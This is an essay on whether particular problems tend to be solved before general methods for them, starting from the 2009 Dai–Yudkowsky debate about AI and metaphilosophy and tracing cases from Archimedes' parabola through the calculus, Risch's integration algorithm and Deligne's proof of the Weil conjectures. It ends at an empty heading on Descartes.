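# Does solving object-level problems usually come before finding methods that solve them?

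## What the question asks and who disagrees about it

People solve problems either one at a time or with a method that works for every problem of a kind. A family that gets a sofa through a narrow doorway by trial and error has solved one problem, and will still have to work out how to get a wardrobe through. Anyone who has learned long multiplication can multiply any two whole numbers, including pairs they have never seen multiplied, such as 123 and 456.

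Whether people usually solve object-level problems before finding methods that solve them is a question about the history of mathematics, science and philosophy, but it also bears on a decision people now face. AI systems may soon take on open questions in philosophy. Some researchers think people should answer the most important of those questions themselves before building such systems, while others would rather work out how philosophical reasoning operates and let the systems do the rest. The choice remains unresolved. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview from June 2026, discusses, among other topics, whether anyone can trust AI on crucial questions about the long-run future before that work is done.

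### Terms

An *object-level problem* is a particular question, such as the area of one curve or the right choice in one decision puzzle. A *method* is a procedure that answers every problem in a stated class, or most of them, without a new idea for each. Long multiplication is a method for the class "products of two whole numbers". A *heuristic* is weaker than a method because it often suggests an answer but guarantees nothing, like the advice to stand a sofa on its end before trying the door.

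Anyone who builds a method needs some way to tell whether it works. A *solved example*, an object-level problem whose answer people already accept, can help them build or test the method. So can a *checker*, a reliable way to tell whether a proposed answer is right with much less work than finding the answer. Anybody can check whether the sofa is through the door by looking, but many philosophical questions have no known checker.

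In an *object-first case*, people had accepted answers to particular problems before they had a method for solving problems of that class. In a *method-first case*, the method came first and then produced new answers. *Metaphilosophy* is the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress; the AI Alignment Forum's entry *Meta-Philosophy* calls it "the philosophy of philosophy itself". To "solve" metaphilosophy would mean understanding philosophical reasoning well enough to specify it the way a textbook specifies long multiplication. *Delegation* means leaving an AI system to reason through a problem, instead of solving it first and giving the system the answer.

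### The exchange of August 2009

The disagreement goes back to a comment thread on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI. In August 2009, the computer engineer Wei Dai, known for his work in cryptography, posted *Towards a New Decision Theory* there. Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, and Dai proposed that a program should choose its output by considering the logical consequences of returning it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher and the site's founder, had been working on a related, unpublished theory, and he congratulated Dai on reaching what he called its key insight.

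Dai then looked back at a post he wrote in 2001 and found that it already contained the essential idea, which he had not pursued. He had been less interested in AI at the time, and he had also thought that an AI ought to be able to come up with such ideas by itself. He still thought so in 2009. He wrote that people should spend some effort studying how they solve problems like these and how they come to pose them. He thought finding the algorithm behind that ability was "perhaps more important than finding a reflectively consistent decision algorithm", meaning a decision rule that an agent free to rewrite its own code would choose to keep. He worried that if builders gave an AI a finished theory, it could be stuck with their mistakes.

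Yudkowsky replied that Dai himself had found a decision theory long before he had found an algorithm for finding decision theories, and that this was "not coincidence." He wrote that people will, with very high probability, start to see through object-level problems before they see through the "meta" problems of how to find object-level answers in general.

His first reason was that the meta problem is much harder. His second was that even partial insight into it immediately speeds up object-level work. Someone with even an informal grasp of parts of the meta problem could find his theory "as easily as falling backward off a tree" by running the algorithm in their head. Any advance on the meta problem therefore shows up first as an advance on the object-level one. He concluded that it is very hard for meta-level work to get ahead of object-level work, though easy to imagine that it has. He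 was extremely skeptical of anyone who claimed to have an algorithm for meta problems while still confused about object-level ones.

He had been using the underlying puzzle to test how would-be AI researchers think. One reason he gave for keeping his theory to himself was that he could then give them a problem he knew to be solvable. His unpublished answer was, at least for him, a solved example.

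Of the two reasons, the argument from difficulty is weaker. A harder problem is solved later if people work on both, but a problem can also be solved later because nobody is working on it, and Dai's complaint was that the meta problem got too little attention. The argument from partial insight survives that objection because it applies even to someone who works only on the meta problem. But it may also support Dai. If a little understanding of how people find decision theories would make the right one easy to find, then studying how people find them might be the fastest way to get it. The object-level answer would still come first, but as a result of the meta work. Both could be right, since Yudkowsky was talking about the order in which results arrive and Dai about where to put the effort.

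Dai granted that much of the reply made good points, but he did not accept its premise. He wrote that he had not "actually found a reflectively consistent decision algorithm yet", because his proposal had huge gaps, which he had acknowledged in the original post. An agent that cannot work out every mathematical fact needs some way to handle its uncertainty about the rest. Dai had none to offer, so he assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that would somehow supply the right beliefs. He also left open how to translate a person's preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs, which his theory required. He called even the instruction to maximize expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities, a temporary placeholder.

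Whether Yudkowsky's example still works depends on which of his phrases we go by. If he meant that Dai had solved the object-level problem but not the meta-level one, the example fails, because Dai had solved neither. If he meant only that people *start* to see through object-level problems earlier, the example works well enough, because Dai had a promising draft of a decision theory but nothing comparable for the algorithm that finds decision theories.

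Yudkowsky's other example was metaethics, the study of what moral words mean and whether there are moral facts. He called it "a solved problem" and asked how likely it was that someone who still found it deeply mysterious could write an AI that would arrive at the correct view. He said he had tried exactly that and, in retrospect, it had not worked. Dai wasn't sure what "solved" referred to and asked for a link. Yudkowsky gave him a wiki page, which he said was created after Dai asked and needed a better summary.

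Few philosophers would agree that metaethics is solved. In his later essay *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, Dai calls it unsolved, with flawed or inconclusive arguments for every proposed solution and wide disagreement among both philosophers and AI alignment researchers. If he is right, metaethics cannot be a case where the object-level solution came first, because it has no accepted solution. That leaves Yudkowsky's report that he once tried to skip the object-level problem and failed, which is some evidence, but only from one attempt by one person.

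### Dai's reading of history

Ten years later Dai set out the opposite view of the past. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) he describes philosophy as what people do when they face questions they have no established method for answering. He suggests that it may be a fully general way to solve problems, and that at least nobody seems to have a reason to think otherwise. But he calls it "painfully slow". On many philosophical questions, a person can spend a lifetime with little chance of reaching justified confidence, and humanity has worked on some for hundreds or thousands of years without a final answer.

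Dai argues that because philosophy is powerful but slow, it is better used to find faster methods for whole classes of problems than to solve the problems one by one. He adds, "This is exactly what happened historically." In his account, people stopped using philosophy to settle individual scientific questions, as natural philosophy once did, and used it to work out science as a method. They also used it to develop logic and the philosophy of mathematics instead of solving particular mathematical problems, and to develop decision theory instead of making particular decisions. Metaphilosophy would be the next step, applying the same approach to philosophy's own problems.

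On this account, philosophers supply the general method, and particular answers follow from it much faster. If history did go that way, someone worried about unsolved philosophical problems has good reason to work on metaphilosophy first.

A commenter under the essay agreed with Yudkowsky and offered more familiar examples. Walking is easier than programming a robot to walk, and adding numbers is easier than specifying an algorithm for addition. People discovered electricity before they understood science well enough to say how a reasoner would discover it. The commenter also argued that people need to know a great deal about a hard philosophical problem, or the class it belongs to, before they can have good reason to believe that running a certain computation would solve it. Another reader said more bluntly that nobody expects much of a man who says he cannot understand mathematics and will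 therefore work on metamathematics.

Dai did not find the examples conclusive. He replied that people already know how to "walk" in the relevant sense, because they already do philosophy, only very slowly. They lack a description of how they do it. The comparison with robots does not settle how hard that description will be to find, or whether it must wait for many more object-level answers. Dai also thought that a general class of problems could be easier to understand than one of its members. Programmers who barely understand some complicated decision might still build an AI with a good decision theory, and the AI would then get the decision right.

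Dai and the commenter disagreed less than the examples suggest. The commenter thought the most hopeful route to metaphilosophy was for philosophers to make large advances on many separate problems, notice a few "generators" that keep producing the solutions, and find reasons to trust those generators on problems they have not yet studied. Dai called their positions pretty close and said he might put a bit more weight on other routes. Elsewhere in the thread, he wrote that he had never meant to suggest that anyone would solve metaphilosophy before someone builds a human-level general AI, and he saw the work as a small chance of a high return.

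### Four questions for each case

Yudkowsky and Dai each appealed to what tends to happen, and neither offered more than a few lines of history. Testing the claims takes dated cases, and the same four questions for each of them:

1. When did people first accept answers to particular problems in the class?
2. When did a general method for the class arrive?
3. What did its makers build the method from?
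4. Did the method then answer problems that were still open?

The two dates give the order, but that order can be accidental. If the makers of a method worked by looking for what solved examples had in common, then the examples had to come first, and we would expect the same order elsewhere. If they started from an abstract idea and paid little attention to the known answers, those answers may have made no difference. The last question distinguishes a method that produces new answers from one that only organizes what people already knew. It also reveals changes over time that a single label would hide. A class that begins with scattered answers and later acquires a method is object-first by its dates, but it may then get nearly all its new answers from the method, which is what someone who came to the subject late would see.

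The answer can depend on what "solved" means. A historian can date when an answer was accepted, but accepted answers are sometimes overturned. One commenter on Dai's 2019 essay gave the example of knowledge, which they said philosophers had "solved" for 2,300 years as justified true belief, until Edmund Gettier thought of counterexamples. Someone who reads the right time off a stopped clock, for instance, has a true belief and a good reason for it, but few would call it knowledge. In 1950 a historian might have listed the definition of knowledge as a problem with an accepted answer. Such reversals are rare where there is a good way to check answers, so dates of acceptance mean more in arithmetic than in ethics.

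The answer also depends on what counts as a "method". If a rough heuristic counts, methods appear very early and history looks method-first. If only a procedure that never fails counts, methods appear late or never, and nearly every case becomes object-first. Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), posted six days after Dai's proposal, falls in between. Yudkowsky wrote that his theory, with the problem set up correctly, would solve 95 per cent of the "Newcomblike" puzzles he had seen in the literature, in which the outcome typically depends on someone's prediction of the agent's choice. That meets the standard of answering most problems in a class. But he also listed open problems and said the theory was visibly incomplete in how it modelled computations that depend on one another, so a user would still have to supply part of each solution by hand.

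The choice of class leaves the most room for argument. A class can be so narrow that a single answer is already a method, or so wide that no method will ever cover it. People can also redefine the class after the fact. A reader of *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* described a game and calculated that an agent using the theory would do worse in it than one using an older rival theory. Yudkowsky found the game interesting, and replied that if he wanted to defend his original claim, he would say the game fell outside the class of problems the claim was about.

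Decision theory can also support either side, depending on what counts as the object-level problem. In 2009 Yudkowsky and Dai treated "what is the right decision theory?" as the object-level problem and whatever algorithm finds such theories as the method. In 2019 Dai treated individual decisions as the object-level problems and decision theory as the method for them. The same work supports Yudkowsky under the first description and Dai under the second, even though the dates of the work don't change. The best way to avoid this ambiguity is to fix the class of problems before looking up any dates, and to use the class that the makers of the method were trying to cover.

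## Areas under curves: single results before the calculus

Finding areas under curves is the clearest case in mathematics of particular problems being solved before there was a general method. Greek geometers had proved a few particular results by about 250 BC, but Isaac Newton did not work out a general method until about 1665 to 1670, and Gottfried Leibniz reached his own version a few years later. The class of problems is also easy to define in advance as finding the area under a given curve.

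### Archimedes and the parabola

A straight line drawn across a parabola, the curve of a thrown ball, cuts off a region called a segment. Archimedes proved that the segment has four-thirds the area of the triangle with the same base and height. MacTutor's *Archimedes*, a page in an online archive of the history of mathematics, reproduces the letter he sent with the proof, in which he wrote that earlier geometers had tried to find the areas of the circle and the ellipse, but he knew of nobody who had tried the parabola.

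Take the parabola y = 1 − x², which meets the x-axis at −1 and 1 and has its top at height 1. The triangle joining those three points has base 2 and height 1, so its area is 1. It leaves two slivers between its sloping sides and the curve. Archimedes fitted a triangle into each sliver, with its third corner on the curve. Each of these has an area of 1/8, so together they add 1/4. Four smaller slivers remain, the triangles that fit into them add 1/16, and every later round adds a quarter of the round before:

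1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ... = 4/3

Archimedes avoided adding infinitely many terms. He proved that stopping after any round and adding a third of the last term gives exactly 4/3, as in 1 + 1/4 + 1/12. The total area of the triangles therefore never reaches 4/3 but gets arbitrarily close to it. The segment can't be larger than 4/3, because then enough triangles would fit inside it to total more than 4/3, and it can't be smaller, because the triangles inside it would eventually exceed its area. This is called the method of exhaustion. It probably goes back to Eudoxus, in the century before Archimedes, and geometers before Archimedes had used the same principle to prove that a pyramid is a third of the prism around it.

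Someone who knows calculus looks instead for a function whose slope at every point is 1 − x². One such function is x − x³/3. It equals 2/3 at x = 1 and −2/3 at x = −1, and the difference is 4/3.

Calculus saves more work on the next problem. For y = 1 − x⁴, the same steps give x − x⁵/5 and an area of 8/5. The triangle method is harder to extend. If we keep halving the base, the first triangle still has an area of 1, but the second round adds 7/16 and the third 31/256. Each round is no longer a quarter of the one before, as it is for parabolas, and the ratio is not fixed, so finding the sum takes a new idea.

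### The lever

A proof by exhaustion also requires knowing the answer in advance, so Archimedes must have had some other way of arriving at 4/3. One clue is that his treatise on the parabola gives two separate proofs, one mechanical and one purely geometric, as *From Aristarchus to Diophantus* explains. The full explanation emerged in 1906, when the philologist J. L. Heiberg examined a medieval prayer book in Constantinople. It was written on reused parchment, from which someone had only partly washed off a tenth-century copy of Archimedes. The most valuable text Heiberg recovered was a letter to Eratosthenes now known as the *Method*, which Heath (1912) translated in *The Method of Archimedes*.

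In the letter, Archimedes found the area by weighing. In modern notation, for the same parabola, his argument uses a triangle of area 4 with corners at (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (−1, 4), whose longest side is tangent to the parabola at (1, 0). He cuts the triangle and the segment into thin vertical strips and imagines a balance with its pivot at x = −1. At x, the triangle's strip has length 2(1 − x) and lies 1 + x from the pivot, and the segment's strip has length 1 − x². Because 2(1 − x)(1 + x) = 2(1 − x²), the triangle's strip, left where it is, balances the segment's strip hung at a distance of 2 on the other side of the pivot.

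The same holds for every strip, so the whole triangle balances the whole segment. Archimedes already knew that a triangle balances as if all its weight were at its centre of gravity, which here is 2/3 from the pivot. So 4 × 2/3 equals twice the segment's area, and the area is 4/3.

Archimedes did not accept this argument as a proof. He wrote, in Heath's translation, that it gives only "a sort of indication that the conclusion is true", though Heath thought it would be rigorous enough for mathematicians of his own day. But in *Method concerning mechanical theorems*, a more recent translation of the letter, Archimedes told Eratosthenes that a proof is easier to find for someone who already has some idea of what to look for.

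Did the method come first? Archimedes certainly thought it was general. In the preface, reproduced in MacTutor's *Archimedes on mechanical and geometric methods*, he predicted that others would use it to discover theorems that had not occurred to him. He used it to find the volume of a sphere and of more unusual solids, such as the region common to two cylinders that cross inside a cube, which fills two-thirds of the cube.

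Still, the method was a heuristic that, by Archimedes' own standard, did not guarantee its results. It worked only if he could find a companion figure whose size and centre of gravity he already knew. He weighed the parabola against a triangle. For the sphere he needed a cylinder and a cone, and he relied on the volume of the cone, which Democritus had stated and Eudoxus had proved. Heath calls the procedure "a clever device for avoiding the particular integration" that the problem would naturally require, by using another integration whose result is known.

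Even if we count heuristics as methods, the method did not come first in this case. Archimedes said his result on the parabola was the first theorem he found by mechanics, so the heuristic had no earlier successes, and it relied on solved examples from the start. The case fits Yudkowsky's argument from partial insight well, because Archimedes understood a little about how to find areas and volumes in general, and this immediately led to several new ones. It fits less well with the idea that people solve particular problems without any general idea of how to approach them.

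The *Method* also shows that the order of proofs in a treatise is not a reliable guide to the order of discovery. Archimedes first found the volume of the sphere, then guessed by analogy that its surface area is four times that of its greatest circle. His finished treatise proves the surface result before the volume result.

### Sums of powers

The *Method* was then lost, and the next advances came from adding up powers of whole numbers. Ibn al-Haytham (965–1039), a mathematician from Basra who worked in Egypt, wanted to find the volume of the solid made by spinning part of a parabola about a line perpendicular to its axis. *Ideas of Calculus in Islam and India* (Katz, 1995) reconstructs his calculation, which divides the solid into n thin discs. The volume of the i-th disc is proportional to (n² − i²)², or n⁴ − 2n²i² + i⁴, so the total depends on the sum of the squares and the sum of the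 fourth powers.

Archimedes had known the formula for the sum of squares, but the one for fourth powers is not obvious. Ibn al-Haytham found it by deriving the sum for each power from the sum for the power below. For the numbers 1 to 4, five times their sum is 50, which equals the sum of their squares, 30, plus the sum of their running totals, 1 + 3 + 6 + 10 = 20. The formula for first powers therefore gives the formula for squares, and the same step leads on to cubes and fourth powers. As n grows, the ratio of the sum of the first n squares to n³ approaches 1/3, and the ratio of the sum of the first n fourth powers to n⁵ approaches 1/5. The solid therefore fills 1 − 2/3 + 1/5, or 8/15, of the cylinder around it.

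His argument works for any power, but he stopped at the fourth. Katz thinks this was probably because he needed no higher power to calculate his volume. By the sixteenth century, mathematicians in Kerala, in south-west India, had sketched a proof that the sum of the kth powers is approximately nᵏ⁺¹/(k + 1) for every k. They used this result to derive infinite series for the sine and cosine, which astronomers wanted for calculating the positions of planets.

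In Europe, Bonaventura Cavalieri, Gilles de Roberval and Pierre de Fermat developed the rule in the 1630s that the area under y = xᵏ from 0 to b is bᵏ⁺¹/(k + 1). Roberval and Fermat compared their work on it in 1636. Both had divided the base into equal parts, drawn one set of rectangles reaching just above the curve and another staying just below it, and used formulas for sums of powers to show that the area lay between the two totals. This is already a method for the narrow class of curves y = xᵏ, since going from k = 4 to k = 17 takes no new idea. No record explains how either man found his formulas for the sums.

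### What Newton and Leibniz added

Newton knew the rule for powers and extended it to other curves by writing them as power series, endless sums of powers of x. For example, the curve y = 1/(1 + x) equals 1 − x + x² − x³ + ... when x is between 0 and 1. Applying the rule to each term gives x − x²/2 + x³/3 − ... as the area from 0 to x. According to Katz, Newton also found a series for the sine by expressing the inverse sine as an area, using the rule to find its series, and then inverting that series.

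Newton and Leibniz also linked areas to tangents. Suppose the right-hand edge of a region under a curve moves right by a small distance h. This adds a strip h wide and about as tall as the curve at that point, so the area grows at a rate equal to the curve's height. If we plot the area as a new curve, the slope of its tangent at each point equals the height of the original curve. We can therefore find the area by finding a function with that slope.

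This helped because slopes follow fixed rules, even for complicated formulas. Mathematicians could work out the slopes of many functions, then read the list backwards to find areas. They could also test any formula for an area by taking its slope, however they had found the formula, whether by a series or by a lucky guess.

The old results passed that test. The slope of xᵏ⁺¹/(k + 1) is xᵏ, as the rule of the 1630s requires, and the parabola's area still comes to 4/3. It is harder to establish how far these results helped Newton and Leibniz find the link. Newton needed the rule for powers to get areas from his series, so that part of his method depended on the earlier work. But the argument about the moving edge uses no solved areas, so someone who had never seen one could follow it. Katz credits the two men with bringing many separate ideas together under the derivative (the slope) and the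 integral (the area) and showing how they connect. On that account, they needed those ideas, but perhaps not every result that people had reached with them.

### From Liouville to Risch

The rules for finding slopes do not work in reverse. A student may recognise 2x·eˣ² as the slope of eˣ², but no finite formula of the usual kind has eˣ² itself as its slope. The area under the curve eˣ² still exists, and a series can give it to any accuracy.

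In *The Integration of Functions of a Single Variable*, Hardy (1916) defined an elementary function as one that can be built in finitely many steps from the operations of arithmetic, roots and other solutions of polynomial equations, exponentials and logarithms. Sines and cosines qualify because they can be written using exponentials of complex numbers. He then asked how to determine whether an elementary function has an elementary integral, and how to find the integral if it does.

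Work on these questions began with the observation that taking the slope of a formula never removes an exponential or a root. A formula's integral should therefore contain only exponentials and roots that are already in the formula. Pierre-Simon Laplace stated this principle early in the nineteenth century but didn't publish a rigorous proof. Hardy remarked that a little reflection and "the consideration of a few particular cases" are enough to convince someone of it, though proving it is harder.

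Joseph Liouville supplied the proof. Singer (2022), in *Comments on Rosenlicht's Integration in Finite Terms*, dates his theorem for algebraic functions to 1834 and the general version to 1835. If a function f has an elementary integral, the integral must have the form

v + c₁ log u₁ + ... + cₙ log uₙ

where the c's are constants, and v and the u's use only ingredients already present in f. One consequence is a test for functions of the form f·eᵍ, where f and g are ratios of polynomials. The integral is elementary exactly when some ratio of polynomials a satisfies f = a′ + a·g′, where the dash means "the slope of". For 2x·eˣ², a = 1 works. For eˣ² alone, we would need 1 = a′ + 2x·a. No polynomial will do, because 2x·a has a higher power of x than anything in a′ can cancel. A fraction fails too, because taking its slope raises the power of its denominator, and again nothing cancels it.

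Liouville's theorem narrowed the search but was not a method for the whole class. In 1916 Hardy described a nearly complete solution for ratios of polynomials. He reported that nobody had a general method for functions containing roots, and wrote that it "would be unreasonable to expect complete answers" to his two questions. Singer quotes a blunter version of that forecast and calls it regrettable.

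In 1968 Maxwell Rosenlicht published the first purely algebraic proof of Liouville's theorem. Risch then gave the procedure that Hardy had thought too much to hope for, in *The problem of integration in finite terms* (1969) and a sequel, *The solution of the problem of integration in finite terms* (1970). The user arranges the function as a tower, in which each level adds one exponential, logarithm or root to the levels below. Liouville's theorem gives the form any answer must take. The user then works down the tower, solving for the unknown parts, and ends with either a formula or a proof that there is none.

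Risch built his method from a theorem about the form of the answer and didn't need a catalogue of solved integrals. Solved classes of integrals mattered more. For example, Rosenlicht's proof of that theorem uses partial fractions, the standard technique for integrating ratios of polynomials.

The procedure has limits. *Undecidable problems* (2012) describes Risch as having "sketched" a positive answer to a precise version of the question. He restricted which constants could appear, because someone who can't tell whether a constant is zero can't tell whether its term is there. For a wider class of functions, no procedure can decide the question. Functions with roots are still hard to integrate, and *A Generalisation of Goursat's Algorithm for Integration in Finite Terms* (2026) adds to the algorithms for special types.

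Even here, experts have accepted wrong answers. Hardy's first edition reproduced a proof by Niels Henrik Abel that J. E. Littlewood later found to be invalid. In 1981 James Davenport asserted that if a family of such integrals has no elementary formula in general, only finitely many of its members can have one. David Masser and Umberto Zannier have since found a family with no general formula in which infinitely many members have one.

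| Class of problems | Early particular answers | General method | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under y = xᵏ | Archimedes' parabola, about 250 BC | Cavalieri, Roberval and Fermat, 1630s | About 1,900 years |
| Area under curves in general | Archimedes' parabola, about 250 BC | Newton, about 1665–1670; Leibniz soon after | About 1,900 years |
| Whether an integral has an elementary formula | Liouville's proofs that some have none, from 1833 | Risch, 1969–1970, with restrictions | About 135 years |

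Few people may have been looking for a general method during much of the 1,900 years between the first single results and the method itself, so the lag may exaggerate how much harder the method was to find. Katz finds no sign that Islamic or Indian mathematicians saw a need to connect their ideas; they apparently wanted them only for specific problems. No one knows whether their work reached Fermat or Roberval. The area rule Newton is known to have built on was only about thirty years old when he started.

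## The Weil conjectures: a general theory built before the answer

The strongest case for building the theory first comes from twentieth-century geometry. In 1949 the French mathematician André Weil published a set of conjectures about how many solutions equations have in finite number systems. Alexander Grothendieck and his collaborators then built an enormous general theory, largely to prove them. In 1973 Grothendieck's student Pierre Deligne used it to prove the last and hardest conjecture.

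### Counting solutions

A finite field is a finite set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. In the simplest ones, counting wraps around as it does on a clock. The five-element field contains 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and 0 comes after 4, so 3 + 4 = 2.

In this field, the only squares are 0, 1 and 4, so the equation y² = x³ + x has a solution for a given x only when x³ + x is one of those.

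| x | x³ + x | y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | none |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | none |

That makes three solutions. Geometers add one "point at infinity" to complete the curve, for a total of 4.

We might have expected 6. Half the non-zero numbers are squares, and each of those has two square roots, so on average there is about one y for each x. In a field of q numbers, we would therefore expect about q + 1 points, including the one at infinity. This equation defines an elliptic curve, and in the 1930s Helmut Hasse proved that the count for an elliptic curve never differs from q + 1 by more than 2√q. Here the difference is 2, and the limit is 2√5, or about 4.5.

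Milne (2015), in *The Riemann Hypothesis over Finite Fields*, sketches a proof that uses maps from the curve to itself, including the Frobenius map, which raises both coordinates to the power q. Points on an elliptic curve can be added together, so for any whole numbers m and n there is a map that takes m times a point and subtracts n times its Frobenius image. The degree of this map, roughly the number of points it sends to the same place, is m² + cmn + qn², where c is the count minus (q + 1). A degree cannot be negative, so c² ≤ 4q, since otherwise the expression would be negative for some m and n. This is Hasse's bound. For our curve, c = −2 and the expression equals (m − n)² + 4n².

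The same curve also has points in larger fields. The five-element field has no square root of 2, and adding one gives a field of 25 numbers of the form a + b√2. The curve has 32 points there and 148 in the field of 125. We can get these counts without a search, because in the field of 5ⁿ numbers the count is

1 + 5ⁿ − αⁿ − βⁿ

where α = 1 + 2i and β = 1 − 2i. Both are complex numbers of size √5, and that fact is equivalent to Hasse's bound holding in all these fields at once.

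Weil conjectured that something similar happens for smooth shapes of any dimension:

1. A finite list of numbers, like 1, α, β and 5 here, determines the counts in every larger field.
2. The list is symmetric. For a d-dimensional shape, if α is on it, so is qᵈ/α.
3. The list matches the holes in the shape that the same equations define over the complex numbers. For an elliptic curve this is the surface of a doughnut, which has one piece, two independent loops and one cavity.
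4. Numbers that match r-dimensional holes have size (√q)ʳ.

Mathematicians call the fourth conjecture the Riemann hypothesis over finite fields, after Riemann's hypothesis about the prime numbers.

### From single curves to a general conjecture

For more complicated curves, the expected bound was 2g√q, where g is the number of holes through the corresponding surface. *Early History of the Riemann Hypothesis in Positive Characteristic* (Oort and Schappacher, 2016) describes how Hasse worked towards it using an idea of Max Deuring's. Weil announced a proof first, in a three-page note in 1940, while he was in a French military prison. The note depended on an "important lemma" that he had not properly proved but trusted because of rough calculations. He later wrote that he would normally have waited, but "in April 1940, who could be sure of a tomorrow?"

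The full proof appeared in 1948. Weil wanted to use methods that Italian geometers had applied over the complex numbers, so he first had to write a book of new foundations to show that those methods were valid over finite fields. So even for curves, he was fairly sure of the answer before he had the theory to justify it. That much theory wasn't strictly necessary. Schoof (2003) presents Enrico Bombieri's version of a later, more elementary proof by Stepanov. The proof constructs a function that vanishes to a high order m at every solution but has at most B poles, the places where a function becomes infinite. A function on such a curve has as many zeros as poles, so m times the number of solutions is at most B. A variation of this argument gives the lower bound.

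The general conjectures also grew out of worked examples. Weil found exact formulas for the number of solutions of equations of the form a₀x₀ᵐ + ... + aᵣxᵣᵐ = 0. Dolbeault told him how many holes the corresponding complex shapes have, and the numbers agreed with his formulas. Weil wrote that this and other examples seemed "to lend some support" to his conjectures, which he already knew to be true for curves. Oort (2014) likewise traces the conjectures to the special cases that Hasse, Weil and others had proved.

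### Grothendieck's rising sea

Mathematicians had good reason to expect holes to matter. In the five-element field, the fifth power of every number is the number itself (2⁵ = 32, which is 2 on the clock), and in larger fields only those same five numbers have this property. A solution therefore has its coordinates in the small field exactly when the Frobenius map leaves it unchanged, so counting these solutions means counting the map's fixed points. For ordinary shapes, Solomon Lefschetz had found a formula in the 1920s that counts a map's fixed points from its effect on the shape's holes. Mathematicians call the algebra that keeps track of holes cohomology. If someone could define a good enough cohomology for shapes over finite fields, every conjecture but the last would follow.

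Deligne's *Quelques idées maîtresses de l'œuvre de A. Grothendieck* opens with a passage from Grothendieck's memoir, *Récoltes et Semailles*, about two extreme ways to prove a theorem. One is to treat the problem as a large, hard nut and attack it with a hammer and chisel. The other, which Grothendieck preferred, is to leave the nut in water until the shell softens and opens by itself. He also compared the unknown thing to a stretch of hard ground that the sea comes to surround. In the English version on nLab, an online mathematics reference, "the sea advances insensibly in silence".

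As a research strategy, this means looking for the most general setting in which a problem makes sense and developing the theory there, in steps that each seem natural, until the original problem is an easy special case. This resembles Dai's suggestion that a whole class of problems can be easier to understand than a single problem in it.

The new cohomology began with a seminar that Jean-Pierre Serre gave in April 1958. The usual way of dividing an algebraic shape into regions is too coarse to detect its holes. Serre got around this at the lowest level by also allowing coverings that lie over a region in several layers. After the talk, Grothendieck told him that this would give the right cohomology in all dimensions. Grothendieck had realised that cohomology needs only a suitable notion of covering, and that the pieces of a covering need not be parts of the shape. But he didn't see how to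 start. Michael Artin took up the idea at Harvard in 1961 and proved the first theorem, and he and Grothendieck developed the theory, called étale cohomology, in a seminar in 1963–64.

Solved examples guided Artin and Grothendieck even here. In the 1950s Serre had explained to Grothendieck that certain elliptic curves, which Hasse had studied in 1936, rule out any such theory with ordinary fractions or real numbers as its coefficients. Artin and Grothendieck could also test their definition over the complex numbers, where mathematicians already knew the right cohomology. The new theory had to agree with it there, and Artin proved that it did.

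Meanwhile, Bernard Dwork had unexpectedly proved the first conjecture without cohomology. His proof, published in 1960, used p-adic analysis, a form of calculus in which two numbers are close if their difference is divisible by a high power of a prime p. It included a calculation similar to one that Weil had tried and failed to extend. According to Kedlaya's lecture notes *The Weil conjectures and examples*, Grothendieck's theory gave a second proof of this part and the first proofs of the symmetry and the match with holes.

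### How Deligne reached the last conjecture

Only the claim about sizes remained to be proved. Hasse's proof of his bound and Weil's proof for curves had each used a different quantity that cannot be negative. In 1960 Serre published a proof of the corresponding result for shapes of every dimension over the complex numbers, which also relied on a theorem about positivity. Around 1964 Bombieri and Grothendieck independently worked out statements that would imply the same result over finite fields, which Grothendieck called the standard conjectures. Roughly, they require the smaller shapes inside a given shape to obey the same rules as cohomology does over the complex numbers. One of them, the conjecture "of Hodge type", would supply the positivity. In 1969 Grothendieck called proving the standard conjectures, along with solving one other problem, "the most urgent task in algebraic geometry".

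Deligne thought they were too hard and looked for another way. He had been following a different subject, automorphic forms, which are functions with a great deal of symmetry. In 1939 Robert Rankin had used a theorem of Edmund Landau's to get part of the way to a conjectured bound on the coefficients of such functions. Deligne adapted the argument in four steps:

1. He placed the shape in a family of shapes that vary with a parameter.
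2. He combined data from the whole family into one series and raised the data to an even power 2m, so that no coefficient could be negative.
3. By Landau's theorem, the first pole of such a series limits the size of the numbers that went into it.
4. Grothendieck's version of the fixed-point formula showed where the pole was.

For the numbers that match holes of the middle dimension d, this gives |α|²ᵐ ≤ qᵐᵈ⁺¹. So |α| is at most (√q)ᵈ multiplied by the 2m-th root of q. With q = 5, the extra factor is about 2.24 for m = 1 and 1.02 for m = 50. Since m can be as large as we like, |α| is at most (√q)ᵈ. By the symmetry, qᵈ/α is also on the list and satisfies the same bound, so |α| is also at least (√q)ᵈ.

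In a conversation that Milne transcribed, Deligne told the mathematician Timothy Gowers that he had first managed this for one kind of shape, hypersurfaces of odd dimension. He became confident that he could "go all the way" only after that. Gowers asked whether it was just good luck that Deligne knew both subjects, and Deligne said emphatically that it was.

The proof is good evidence for building theory first, because Deligne could not have carried out the fourth step without Grothendieck's work. The citation for Deligne's 2013 Abel Prize calls the new cohomology "a basic tool" in the proof. But the theory did not make the problem easy, although the image of the sea suggests it should have. The missing idea came from a 34-year-old paper in another field, and Deligne found it by looking for a weak point in one problem, much as someone with a chisel would.

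Grothendieck's plan still cannot be carried out, because the standard conjectures remain unproved (Baez, 2023, *Motivating Motives*). Over the complex numbers, the standard conjecture of Hodge type follows from known theorems (*Standard conjecture of Hodge type for powers of abelian varieties*, 2025), but over finite fields mathematicians have proved only special cases. In October 2026, *An explicit form of the standard conjecture of Hodge type* (2026) still stated it as a conjecture and dealt with one family of shapes. Another of the standard conjectures is known to hold over finite fields, but its proof uses Deligne's theorem, which Grothendieck had planned to derive from the standard conjectures.

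In a 1986 letter quoted in The Big Questions' *the generalist* (2014), Serre asked Grothendieck whether he had given up most of his mathematics for a deeper reason than tiredness. Serre went on to discuss Grothendieck's habit of dissolving problems in "a rising tide of general theories".

### Descartes and the problem of Pappus

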